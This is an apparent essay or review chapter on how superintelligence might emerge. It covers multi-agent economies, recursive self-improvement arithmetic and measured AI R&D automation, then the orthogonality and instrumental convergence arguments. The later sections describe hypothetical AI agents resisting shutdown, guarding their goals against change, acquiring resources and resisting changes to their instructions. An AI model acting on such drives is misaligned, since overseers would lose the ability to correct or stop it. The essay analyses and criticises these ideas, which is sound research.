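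As a group grows, it eventually spends more of its effort on coordination, so each new member adds less. Specialisation might partly overcome this. Genewein and colleagues note that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity while growing his own food, even with every physics book to hand. Specialised farmers produced enough to feed physicists. Agents that specialise might similarly free up computing power, which the group can use to run more agents. A larger group has room for specialisms that weren't worthwhile before, and these free up still more computing power. Genewein and colleagues treat this as a form of recursive self-improvement, because each gain helps to produce the next.

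How far this process goes depends on how quickly the gains shrink. If each round of specialisation saves enough for the group to grow by ten percent, the group will nearly double after seven rounds and keep growing at the same rate. But if the first round adds ten percent and each later round adds half the percentage of the one before, the group will never grow by more than about 21 percent in total.

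Evidence from current systems is discouraging for this idea. Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's agents is often superficial, because the "specialists" are usually one general model with different instructions. Such groups often gain by working on several things at once, not by being good at different things. They consider it unclear whether this will change. (Experiments have compared groups of agents with single agents, and a later section covers them.)

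### An explosion that includes people

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect rapid growth in intelligence but think the usual picture of a single enormous mind is "almost certainly wrong". They argue that earlier leaps came from new ways of living and working together, not from better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let people build on what earlier generations knew, and writing and law let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe could record grain deliveries without understanding the economy his records helped run.

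They expect the next leap to involve eight billion people and eventually trillions of AI agents. One person might direct many agents in the morning and share a single agent with hundreds of colleagues in the afternoon. An agent with a hard problem could make copies of itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. To keep this under control, they propose institutions with fixed roles. A court works because everyone knows what a judge and a lawyer are supposed to do, whoever holds the positions. In the same way, a labour ministry's AI could have the role of checking companies' hiring software for discrimination.

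The historical argument is suggestive but incomplete. Our ancestors had to become smarter together because nobody could enlarge or copy a brain. Developers can do both with an AI model, so the pattern seen in primates and scribes might not apply to machines.

Evans and colleagues also rely on their own finding that some reasoning models solve hard problems by simulating a debate between several points of view. They take this as evidence that good reasoning is social even within one mind. That may be true, but the debate happens inside a single model, and if one system can criticize its own reasoning this way, it has less need for a society of other systems.

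The argument also doesn't show that people will keep their place. Evans and colleagues say that people "remain in the loop", but this reads more as a recommendation than a prediction. If it matters only that someone fills the role of judge, a machine might fill it too. A later section covers the possibility that people gradually lose their influence in this way.

The agreement among these forecasts is also weaker evidence than it looks. *Distributional AGI Safety*, *Virtual Agent Economies* and *From AGI to ASI* all come from Google DeepMind and share an author, Matija Franklin. Evans and his co-authors belong to another research team at Google.

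### A market of specialists or one large firm

The main objection to all these views is that one integrated system might beat a market of specialists. The economist Ronald Coase raised the underlying issue in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), where he asked why companies exist if markets coordinate people so well. A typist, for example, could sell each page to the highest bidder instead of working for a company.

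Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find a seller, agree on a price and make sure the seller delivers. A company avoids many of these costs because a manager can tell an employee what to do. But managing people also has costs, which tend to rise as the company grows. A company will therefore take work inside until buying the next piece of work from someone else would be just as cheap.

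Suppose the cannery needs a new label. An outside design agent charges $40, and finding it, agreeing on terms and checking its work costs another $15. A copy of the cannery's own agent could design the label for $50, so the owner keeps the job in-house. Then a shared protocol cuts the extra costs from $15 to $5. The outside agent now costs $45 in total, so the owner hires it.

This is why easier communication doesn't automatically favour one large firm. It makes agents easier to manage, but also easier to trade with. The better argument for the firm is about trust. An outside agent may hide its lowest price or exaggerate the quality of its work, and a faster connection doesn't remove its reason to do so. Copies of one model that work for the same owner can share everything they know, and if they also pursue the same goal, they don't need contracts with one another.

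Human companies stop growing partly because departments pursue their own interests. A company staffed by copies of one AI model might have much less of this problem, and it would need fewer layers of managers. It could keep taking over work it used to buy from others, until most economic activity happened inside it. The decisive improvements might then come from better versions of that one model, and little of the patchwork would remain.

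Defenders of the market have several replies. Hayek's point about scattered knowledge still applies, since a rival mine has no reason to hand over its geological surveys. Someone else may also own the port or the patent that the firm needs, and competition law may stop the firm from buying either. Copies of a model are also likely to share blind spots, so a thousand copies may all overlook a flaw in a bridge design that a competitor's model might catch. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how much identical models can gain from working together.

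Drexler replies instead that a single system would still need a division of labour inside it. A system that handled chemistry, accounting and sales would still contain specialists in each. This is probably true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection. A company running a million specialised copies of one system might qualify as a collective superintelligence, but it would have one owner and perhaps one goal, which would make it very different from a market.

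Cheap copies seem likely to produce larger firms than exist today, with more of the work done inside them. They don't obviously produce a single firm, at least while different people own the mines, the data and the computers. So an economy could become superintelligent through trade, but the traders might be a few huge automated companies rather than millions of small specialists.

Even that would take time, and Alexander didn't expect there to be enough. He offered the ascended economy to describe a world where AI reaches human level but doesn't improve explosively soon afterwards. He thought people in that world could at least see superintelligence coming, and many companies would approach it at about the same time. But he guessed that superintelligence would "explode while still in the lab", before anyone could build an economy around it.

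## The view that it arrives suddenly, inside AI development

Alexander's guess that superintelligence would come out of a laboratory follows a much older argument. In that argument, the economy funds the research and builds the chips, but the decisive step is AI improving AI, which happens too quickly for trade to play much part.

### From Good to Bostrom

The statistician I. J. Good made the argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design a better one than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

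Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement", argued that we should expect steep gains because a modest change in design can make an enormous difference to what a mind can do. A human brain is only three or four times as large as a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts, yet people have landed on the Moon, whereas chimpanzees fish for termites with sticks. Evolution also didn't get better at designing brains as the brains improved, but an AI that worked on its own design would get better at designing as it improved.

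In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a system's rate of improvement as the skilled effort that goes into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If a laboratory has a thousand researchers and its AI does as much research as another hundred, the AI contributes little of the effort. Once the AI does the work of five thousand, it contributes most of the effort, and each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. Progress then speeds up as long as effort grows faster than the difficulty of improving the system. Bostrom thought that if this happened fast enough, the leading project could gain an unbeatable advantage over rivals only a few months behind.

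Like Drexler's services, this process doesn't need a single program that rewrites itself. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the loop can run through a whole research operation of AI agents, people, automated tests and data centres, as long as the gains from one round increase the capacity for the next. The main difference from Drexler's services or a patchwork AGI is that the improvements stay inside one organisation.

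### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson argued against Yudkowsky in late 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared. Hanson accepted that growth could speed up suddenly, but he expected the whole economy to speed up together. In *Economics of the Singularity*, an article from the same year, he estimated that the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 900 years when they farmed, and every 15 years after industry took over. After another jump of similar size, it would double every few months or even weeks.

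He doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In the past, growth came from many innovations, most of them small and scattered across many firms. An ironworks with a better furnace, for example, had an advantage for a few years, until its rivals copied the furnace. Meanwhile, its cheaper iron went into other firms' machines, and it bought better pumps invented elsewhere. No firm could leave the rest behind, because none made enough of what it needed.

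Hanson illustrated this with an imaginary company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. Douglas Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, had tried something similar in the 1960s, when his team built software to make its own members better at building software. The team's ideas changed computing, but through other companies that adopted them. Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak, because a mouse helps an engineer edit a document but doesn't improve the brain that does the inventing, whereas AI that improves AI research improves the inventor.

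That is a good answer about the strength of the loop, but it doesn't show that the gains would stay in one place. Hanson expected AI projects that shared their parts and knowledge to beat those that developed everything alone. Yudkowsky thought minds with different designs would have little to share.

Later evidence favours Hanson on the size of the steps. In a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible and build on one another's records. According to The Decoder, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, analysed the contest and found that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster. That is an average gain of about 4 percent per improvement. Most of the work went into ideas that failed. Genewein and colleagues also attribute most past gains in AI's efficiency to small changes that add up.

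But one laboratory with enough researchers can also accumulate small steps, and AI researchers that it can copy would suit this work well. So the evidence is stronger against a single brilliant insight than against a single project pulling ahead.

### How quickly the improvements could come

AI that does research adds to the research workforce, but the easy ideas run out as it works. The outcome depends on which effect is stronger, and forecasters summarise this in a number called r. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of all the research effort so far. (Software that is twice as efficient gets the same result from half the computing power.)

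Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. For the software to double, total research effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But each doubling also lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, and so do the work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

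If r is 1.5, this factor is about 0.79 and progress accelerates. If r is 0.7, it is about 1.35 and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time. The table shows how many months each doubling takes if the first takes a year.

| Doubling | r = 1.5 | r = 1 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 9.5 | 12 | 16 |
| Third | 7.6 | 12 | 22 |
| Fourth | 6.0 | 12 | 29 |
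| Tenth | 1.5 | 12 | 174 |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. If r is 1.5, the first ten take a little over four years and the next ten take about five months. Infinitely many doublings would take 12 ÷ (1 − 0.79), or about 58 months. If r is 0.7, the first ten doublings take more than fifty years.

By the same arithmetic, a small lead could become a large one. If two laboratories follow the r = 1.5 path three months apart, the leader's software is about 20 percent more efficient than its rival's after the first year. When the leader completes its tenth doubling, its software is three and a half times as efficient, although the rival is still only three months behind. If the rival can copy or buy the leader's improvements, as Hanson expected, the gap stays smaller.

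### Where the model breaks down

No real process can fit infinitely many doublings into 58 months. Genewein and colleagues call this kind of growth hyperbolic and expect practical limits to slow it long before it becomes infinite, making the curve S-shaped. It is more useful to ask how far the growth would get before it slowed.

The model assumes that r stays the same, although some kinds of improvement have a low ceiling. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip. If this code already uses half of the chip's capacity, it can become at most twice as efficient. AI could produce a burst of progress by improving this code, then stall unless it could also improve something else.

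Training takes time as well. In the r = 1.5 case, the seventh doubling takes three months. If each doubling needs a new model, and a laboratory needs three months to train one, doublings stop getting faster at that point. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, consider both this limit and the cost of experiments, and conclude that laboratories might find ways around them. For instance, a laboratory could make some improvements by upgrading an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch.

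Experiments are probably the more serious problem, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. The EA Forum's summary of Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, assumes that computing power supplies about two thirds of research effort and researchers supply the rest. If only the number of researchers grows, the effective value of r falls to about a third of its original value, so an r of 1.5 would become 0.5 and the explosion would turn into a slowdown. But a better researcher may learn more from each experiment, and nobody knows how far this could make up for a lack of chips.

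Some software improvements also help only in large training runs, so a laboratory with better algorithms but no additional chips might gain little. Estimates of past software progress come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so they may overstate how fast software would improve if that growth stopped.

### How much of the research AI already does

Some company leaders say the explosion has begun. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* quotes OpenAI head Sam Altman as saying, "We are now, like, in the singularity." It adds that people still choose the research goals, check the results and oversee the data centres.

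In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale from no AI involvement to fully autonomous work, with no person involved. One level below the top, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from less than 1 percent in February. It led or collaborated on more than 90 percent, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

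This is a rapid change, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't measure how much faster the work gets done. If Claude did its 26 percent instantly and everything else took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast, because 74 percent of it would remain. The true gain could be larger, since Claude also speeds up work it shares with people. Even so, Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. The company built the index from internal records, such as Slack messages, which outsiders can't easily check.

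Willison (2026) describes a chart published by OpenAI that shows its median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steep rise at the end came when staff got access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it doesn't measure how many good ideas OpenAI gets for its money.

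Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that standard tests of AI's abilities may not reflect how much research AI automates in practice. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, concludes that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to accelerate progress much. *When AI Builds AI*, a workshop report from Georgetown University's CSET, concludes that extreme scenarios, such as an intelligence explosion, may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

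The speedrun is a small direct test. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve an already highly optimised version of the training program, and the models have made only small contributions. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent with a robot that helps to pick apples. The robot quickly clears the lowest branches, but people still have to climb for the rest. A better robot can reach higher, so the question is whether each new generation of AI can find as many new improvements as the previous one did.

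### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, try to estimate this. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if better AI is enough to keep speeding up progress without any growth in researchers, chips or other outside inputs. The strength of the loop is the product of three links:

1. how much extra research effort improves the software, which is r again;
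2. how much better software improves AI's abilities;
3. how much more capable AI adds to research effort.

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself. Good's conclusion doesn't follow from his premise, because a machine could design better machines and the gains could still shrink each time.

They put the first link at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. For the second link, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would have to double research effort, or about 15 percent more effort per point.

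The third link is the hardest to measure. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a more recent survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is below the threshold.

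At 9 percent, doubling the efficiency of the software increases research effort by just under half. But with r at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much work. So if the number of people and chips stayed fixed, each doubling would take about 1.35 times as long as the last, almost exactly as in the r = 0.7 column. Companies have avoided this slowdown by adding people and chips, which investors and customers pay for. For now, much of the growth in research effort that the sudden view expects from the loop still comes from the economy.

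The true return could be lower or higher than this estimate. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely exaggerated, and if the true gain were twofold, the return would be only about 4 percent per point. But they also think the return has been rising. If the first 8 points added nothing and the last 8 produced the entire fourfold gain, the recent return would be about 19 percent per point, well above the threshold. In a METR note (2026), two of the economists say they "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration". The calculation is good evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining on average over this period, but weak evidence about the next few years.

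Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop that runs through the economy. More capable AI earns more money, which buys the chips and data needed to produce still more capable AI. In principle, this loop could sustain an acceleration even if AI never improved its own software, although it would be slower because chips and data centres take time to build. A single company can run a version of it by reinvesting its own revenue. The sudden and economic views therefore overlap, since a laboratory that grows by selling its models is using both loops.

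### A warning from inside the field

Later in September, more than 20 researchers published a more alarming assessment, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. They argue that only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI, but full automation could add the equivalent of millions more, because a company can run many copies of an automated researcher at once. Years of progress might then take months or less.

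According to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, a Chinese news report on the paper, r was about 1.2 to 1.9 in past data from three areas of AI research; if AI research became fully automatic and these returns continued, the pace of progress could rise tenfold in about a year and a half. Work that now takes a year would then take about five weeks.

In the simple model with r at 1.5, the pace also rises tenfold, but only after ten doublings, which took 52 months in the table. For ten doublings to take 18 months, the first would have to take about four. At today's rate of about threefold a year, software efficiency doubles in seven or eight months, so automation would have to make research almost twice as fast immediately. This seems plausible if millions of AI researchers join a few thousand people, unless the AIs spend most of their time waiting for chips. If the bottleneck in experiments cut r to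 a third of its value, even the top of the range would fall to about 0.6.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much AI helps with research now, when people still do much of it, while Chan, Winter and colleagues ask what would happen if AI did all of it. The two papers therefore don't directly contradict each other. The loop could be weak until AI takes over the last human tasks, and then strengthen quickly.

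InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) reports that the signatories accept that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. They signed as individuals, not for their employers. Their positions give some of them access to evidence that outsiders lack, but also a stake in how important people think their work is.

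### Technology that takes decades to spread

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that even rapid progress in laboratories would transform the world suddenly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, and distinguish inventing new methods from building products and getting people to use them. Each stage has its own delays. For example, the software company Epic made a tool to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. Companies can discover such failures only by trying their tools on real patients, and they have to do this slowly because mistakes can kill.

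This argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI research. The people who build AI models are also the first to use them, they can test much of their code in minutes, and a failed experiment rarely hurts anyone. Claude's share of Anthropic's research work rose from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months. So the change could be fast inside AI laboratories and slow almost everywhere else.

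Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve AI software from the broad ones that are useful in the economy. AI might become brilliant at mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, but improve much more slowly at running a hospital. If so, the first jump in ability might not produce a superintelligence, which requires broad abilities. The system would still have to learn about the world from patients, factories and customers, unless its narrow skills led it to a much better way of learning.

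### Ideas that become harder to find

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions whether this kind of growth is plausible, arguing that an intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders haven't provided evidence to match. Good ideas usually become harder to find. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping up that pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He adds that more computing power doesn't automatically mean proportionally more intelligence. Computers have become vastly more powerful since the 1960s, but their intelligence hasn't grown at the same rate.

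Thorstad is right that nobody should assume sustained acceleration, and Genewein and colleagues cite him when they call it "a strong assumption". But his chip example is weaker evidence against an explosion than it seems. Over roughly forty years, the number of transistors doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little more than four doublings. By this measure r was close to 5, far above the threshold of 1. Ideas did become harder to find, but not fast enough to stop an explosion if better chips had multiplied the number of chip designers. Better chips didn't do that because the designers were people.

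His point about computing power is harder to answer. The simple model assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but if they are copies with the same blind spots, they would do less than that.

### The last tenth

The steps in a process that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole process can go. If those steps take a tenth of the total time, the process can become at most ten times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 90 for thinking and programming and 10 for waiting while a model trains. If AI does the thinking and programming a hundred times as fast, that work takes less than a day, but the project still takes almost 11 days. It is only about nine times as fast as before.

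Anthropic has already run into this problem. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude now produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck.

Defenders of the sudden view reply that the remaining tenth is also a target for automation. Once a step holds up the whole project, saving time on it matters far more than before, so people and AI will concentrate on it. If the laboratory in the example learned to get the same information from a one-day training run, the project would take less than two days, and the total speed-up would rise from ninefold to more than fiftyfold. AI could also take over the code review, if people trusted it to.

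The strength of this reply depends on what the last tenth consists of. A laboratory might automate code review within months, but it can't build a new power station or chip factory as quickly, and it has to persuade other people to let it build. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If software alone can advance progress far enough, the laboratory may not need to wait for construction or permission. Otherwise, it will have to keep buying from the wider economy while the rest of the world catches up.

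## The view that its final goals are open but its methods can be foreseen

Whether a superintelligence came from a laboratory or an economy would not determine its goals, and it could be brilliant at reaching them whatever they were. Bostrom (2012) claims in *The Superintelligent Will* that we can infer almost nothing about a system's final goals from its intelligence, but that we can often foresee what it will try to obtain in pursuit of them.

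### What the orthogonality thesis claims

The first claim, that final goals are open, is known as the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom holds that an agent could in principle have "more or less any final goal", however intelligent it is. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine with enough of this skill could use it to cure malaria or to count the grains of sand on one beach.

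He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Armstrong says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that such cases make the thesis false if we take it literally. He defends a narrower version, which says that highly intelligent agents can exist with almost any final goal, as long as the goal isn't too complicated to work with and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

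Both versions are about what is possible, and neither implies that all goals are equally likely. A cargo ship can carry almost anything, but a ship leaving Chile is more likely to carry copper than pianos. Its port and owner help predict its cargo, while the power of its engine helps little. According to the orthogonality thesis, a system's intelligence is similarly little help in predicting its goals.

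### The arguments for it

Bostrom's main argument is that the search for a good plan can serve any goal. A program that finds the cheapest way to ship tin could find the most expensive way if a programmer reversed one instruction, and the search would take at least as much skill.

Armstrong starts with AIXI, an imaginary agent with unlimited computing power that learns to maximize whatever reward it receives. Nobody can build AIXI, but he imagines giving it the task of designing a machine that could run in our world and would pursue a particular goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must say that for some goals even AIXI would fail, and that a human society would also fail, even if it had a million years and a powerful being had threatened to destroy everyone unless they succeeded.

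He then argues that AI resembling people could have any goal that people have, from those of saints to those of serial killers. People do an even wider range of things for pay. If a programmer put an "employer" and an "employee" into one system, the employee part would work towards anything the employer part could measure.

Suppose people can build an oracle, a superintelligent system that only answers questions. They could connect it to an ordinary AI whose goal is to count sand. The AI would ask the oracle which of its options leads to the most counted sand, and choose it. Together, the two would be a superintelligent sand counter. Anyone who denies that such a system is possible has to say that nobody could build the oracle, even though any superintelligence must be able to predict the results of actions.

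An oracle with its own goals might slant its answers, and the oracle and the agent consulting it would then pursue something other than the agent's goal. But this wouldn't show that every superintelligence ends up with the same goal. Armstrong points out that if designers miss the goal they aim for, accidents seem more likely to produce many different goals than the same one.

The thesis therefore seems sound as a claim about possible minds, but it gives little indication of which minds people will create. Armstrong expects designers to aim for a narrow range of goals, and he thinks the thesis is useful to them mainly as a warning that intelligence alone won't give an AI good goals.

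### Three grounds for prediction

Bostrom lists three ways to predict what a superintelligence would pursue:

- **Design.** If the designers can make it stably pursue the goal they choose, we can predict that it will pursue that goal.
- **Inheritance.** A detailed digital copy of a human brain might keep that person's motives, even after upgrades, unless the copying or the upgrades corrupted them.
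- **Instrumental convergence.** Some means are useful for almost any goal, so we can expect a capable agent to seek them even if we don't know what it ultimately wants.

He had a single agent in mind, and the first two are harder to apply to a superintelligence that grew out of an economy. The cannery owner knows what she told her purchasing agent to do, and a tin supplier knows what he told his sales agent to do. But nobody chose a goal for the two agents together, and a market doesn't necessarily behave as if it had one, as the example of Ines and Tom showed.

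The designers' intentions would be more informative if a few huge automated companies did most of the business, since each would have owners and a stated purpose. Even then, an outsider would need to know how the company combined the judgements of its parts, as with the cannery's three directors. People also design the rules of a market, such as what counts as fraud. If governments can enforce these rules, we can use them to predict some of the things agents won't do, but not what the agents are trying to achieve.

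An economy would inherit human motives more loosely than a copied brain would. Language models learn from human writing, and automated companies would take over the contracts, accounts and customers of human ones. But human motives vary so much that this narrows the possible goals less than it seems to. A model trained on a wide range of writing learns how both generous merchants and swindlers behave. An economy would also inherit mostly what people do at work. A bookkeeper may balance the accounts to pay for her daughter's piano lessons, but a program trained on her work would learn how she balances them and not why.

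Instrumental convergence is the only one of the three that requires neither a designer nor a human template, but it does require an agent with a goal. If a market as a whole has no goal, the argument doesn't apply to it, though it can still apply to every company and purchasing agent in the market.

### Why different goals lead to the same means

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He imagined a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. It would resist being switched off, because a robot that is off can't play, and it would try to acquire more computing power. Omohundro expected such tendencies in any advanced AI unless its designers counteracted them. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

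With its assumptions written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal that depends on the future, and it chooses actions by how well they serve that goal.
2. Certain means would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
3. An intelligent agent will usually recognise this.
4. Getting these means will usually cost the agent less, by its own standards, than it gains from having them.
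5. So intelligent agents with very different final goals will probably seek the same means.

Bostrom names five such means. One is survival, since an agent that still exists next year can go on working towards its goal. Another is keeping the same final goal, because an agent that stopped wanting to count sand would stop counting it. The others are better thinking, better technology and more resources.

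He gives exceptions to most of them. An agent with reliable expert advice might not need to become more intelligent itself. The sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain. An agent might also change its final goal on purpose to win the trust of others. If the tin supplier's agent could adopt keeping promises as a final goal, and prove it had done so, the cannery would be more willing to pay in advance. This exception could be important in an economy of agents that can inspect one another's programs.

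Even a modest goal can lead an agent to acquire many resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count. Suppose it is 99 percent sure after the first count, and each new check removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. The second count then raises its chance of success by 0.9 percentage points, the third by 0.09 and the fourth by 0.009. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it will never stop. But if it considers each check as bad as losing 0.05 percentage points of that chance, it will stop after the third count. The conclusion depends heavily on the fourth premise.

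His argument is clearest for a superintelligence without serious rivals, which could gather resources easily and safely. He says that other powerful agents complicate the argument in ways nobody fully understands. An economy would contain many such agents, and a company that arrives late may find that others already own all the mines.

### Gallow's objection

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow argues that an agent won't necessarily try to get something just because it would be useful. A billion dollars would help most people with their goals, yet few try to become billionaires, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some reply that these drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers in *Instrumental Divergence* that this reply assumes we know what the superintelligence wants, since a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, and that according to the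 orthogonality thesis we don't know this.

He tests the argument with an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are random. He gives each complete way the world could go a number for how much Sia would like it. He draws these numbers independently from distributions that are symmetric around the same average. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected value.

Gallow proves that, for any two options, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if the first is "acquire a fortune" and the second is "dance the Macarena". With three or more options, however, Sia can be more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three such biases.

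**Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance.** Suppose two options each lead to one certain outcome, while a third could lead to any of four others with equal probability. The third option's value is the average of four random numbers, so it is rarely very high or very low. If the numbers follow a bell curve, Sia will choose the third option about 28 percent of the time and each of the others about 36 percent.

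Sia tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and later choose between A and B, or adopt new desires that will make her choose A. Two of the three possible endings require her to keep her desires. Each ending is equally likely to be her favourite, so she will keep her desires two times out of three.

**Sia tends to choose options that give her more choices later.** Suppose that each day for ten days she can either take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different one. The first prize has a one in ten chance of being her favourite, so she will wait on the first day nine times out of ten.

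Gallow therefore finds a general bias towards only one item on Bostrom's list, keeping the same goals. He finds none towards survival, better thinking, better technology or more resources. The bias towards having more choices can work against survival. In one of his examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives the roulette she gets the same choice again. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so she will usually play.

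### Whether random desires are a fair test

A reader of Gallow's draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, objected that none of the models contained anything like gaining power. Gallow's central theorem compares two complete plans, but the important question is how the best plans begin. If Sia had a million turns to change the world a little at a time, she could spend the first improving her tools, so that every later change was ten times as large. A given plan that began this way might be no more likely to please her than a given plan that didn't, but nearly all of her best plans could still begin with better tools.

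Gallow replied that two biases would oppose each other. More plans would include an early move that opened up more choices, which would favor that move, but those plans might also leave more to chance, which would count against it. He didn't know which bias would be stronger in the reader's example. The reader answered that one could remove both biases by making the results certain and giving Sia the same number of choices either way, and that better tools would still help.

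Other readers criticised the assumption that Sia's desires for different worlds are unrelated. Under that assumption, knowing that she loves a world with a thousand paperclips doesn't help us predict how she would feel about one with a thousand and one. Very few goals that anyone has described are like this. For example, the cannery's purchasing agent prefers cheaper packaging across millions of possible worlds, and money helps it in most of them.

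The readers seem right about the power to shape events. If better tools let an agent reach far more of the outcomes it might want, agents with many different goals would have reason to improve their tools. But Gallow is right that one can't establish this from the nature of rationality alone, because it also depends on what an agent would have to give up, the risks, and the choices it actually faces. He also doubts that random desires are realistic, since a system trained for a task seems more likely to want to do that task. He assumes them only for the sake of argument.

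In an economy, desires would be even less random. Many people would give their agents the goal of making money, and those agents would seek resources because that was their job, so we could predict this without a theory of convergence. The theory is more useful for predicting their other behavior, such as resisting changes to their instructions.

### How much is enough

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin makes a different criticism in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*. An action promotes a goal, on the natural reading, if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that we always have to name the alternative we are comparing the action with, and that a reason to do something is a reason to do it rather than something else.

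In Sharadin's example, a man named Brett has a reason to eat people rather than poison, almost whatever he wants. This would matter only if Brett often had to choose between the two. Similarly, almost any agent has a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but this isn't very worrying because an agent will rarely face only those two options. It would be much more worrying if almost any agent had a reason to acquire extreme rather than moderate resources, but Sharadin says this is false for many goals. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner shop is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

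The example of the agent with 32 paperclips partly answers this. Even with more than enough wire, the agent can use extra resources to become a little more certain of success. The same may be true of many goals that seem modest, unless they have a deadline or the agent places some value on leaving things alone. In the gum example, extra resources don't help mainly because of the deadline, which leaves no time to spend a million dollars on a more reliable shop.

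Sharadin's argument is therefore most convincing for small, urgent jobs, such as ordering Tuesday's cans. But many companies have goals without a natural limit, and an agent told to "earn as much as possible" has a reason to prefer extreme resources to moderate ones. Sharadin argues that nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligence might have are like this. He is right if every possible goal counts, but in an economy the goals depend on what buyers want, and many buyers want open-ended ones.

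### Unpredictable moves and predictable results

Even if we knew which means a superintelligence would seek, we might not know how it would get them. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that science-fiction authors increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could describe faster spaceships but couldn't write convincingly about the decisions of minds much greater than their own.

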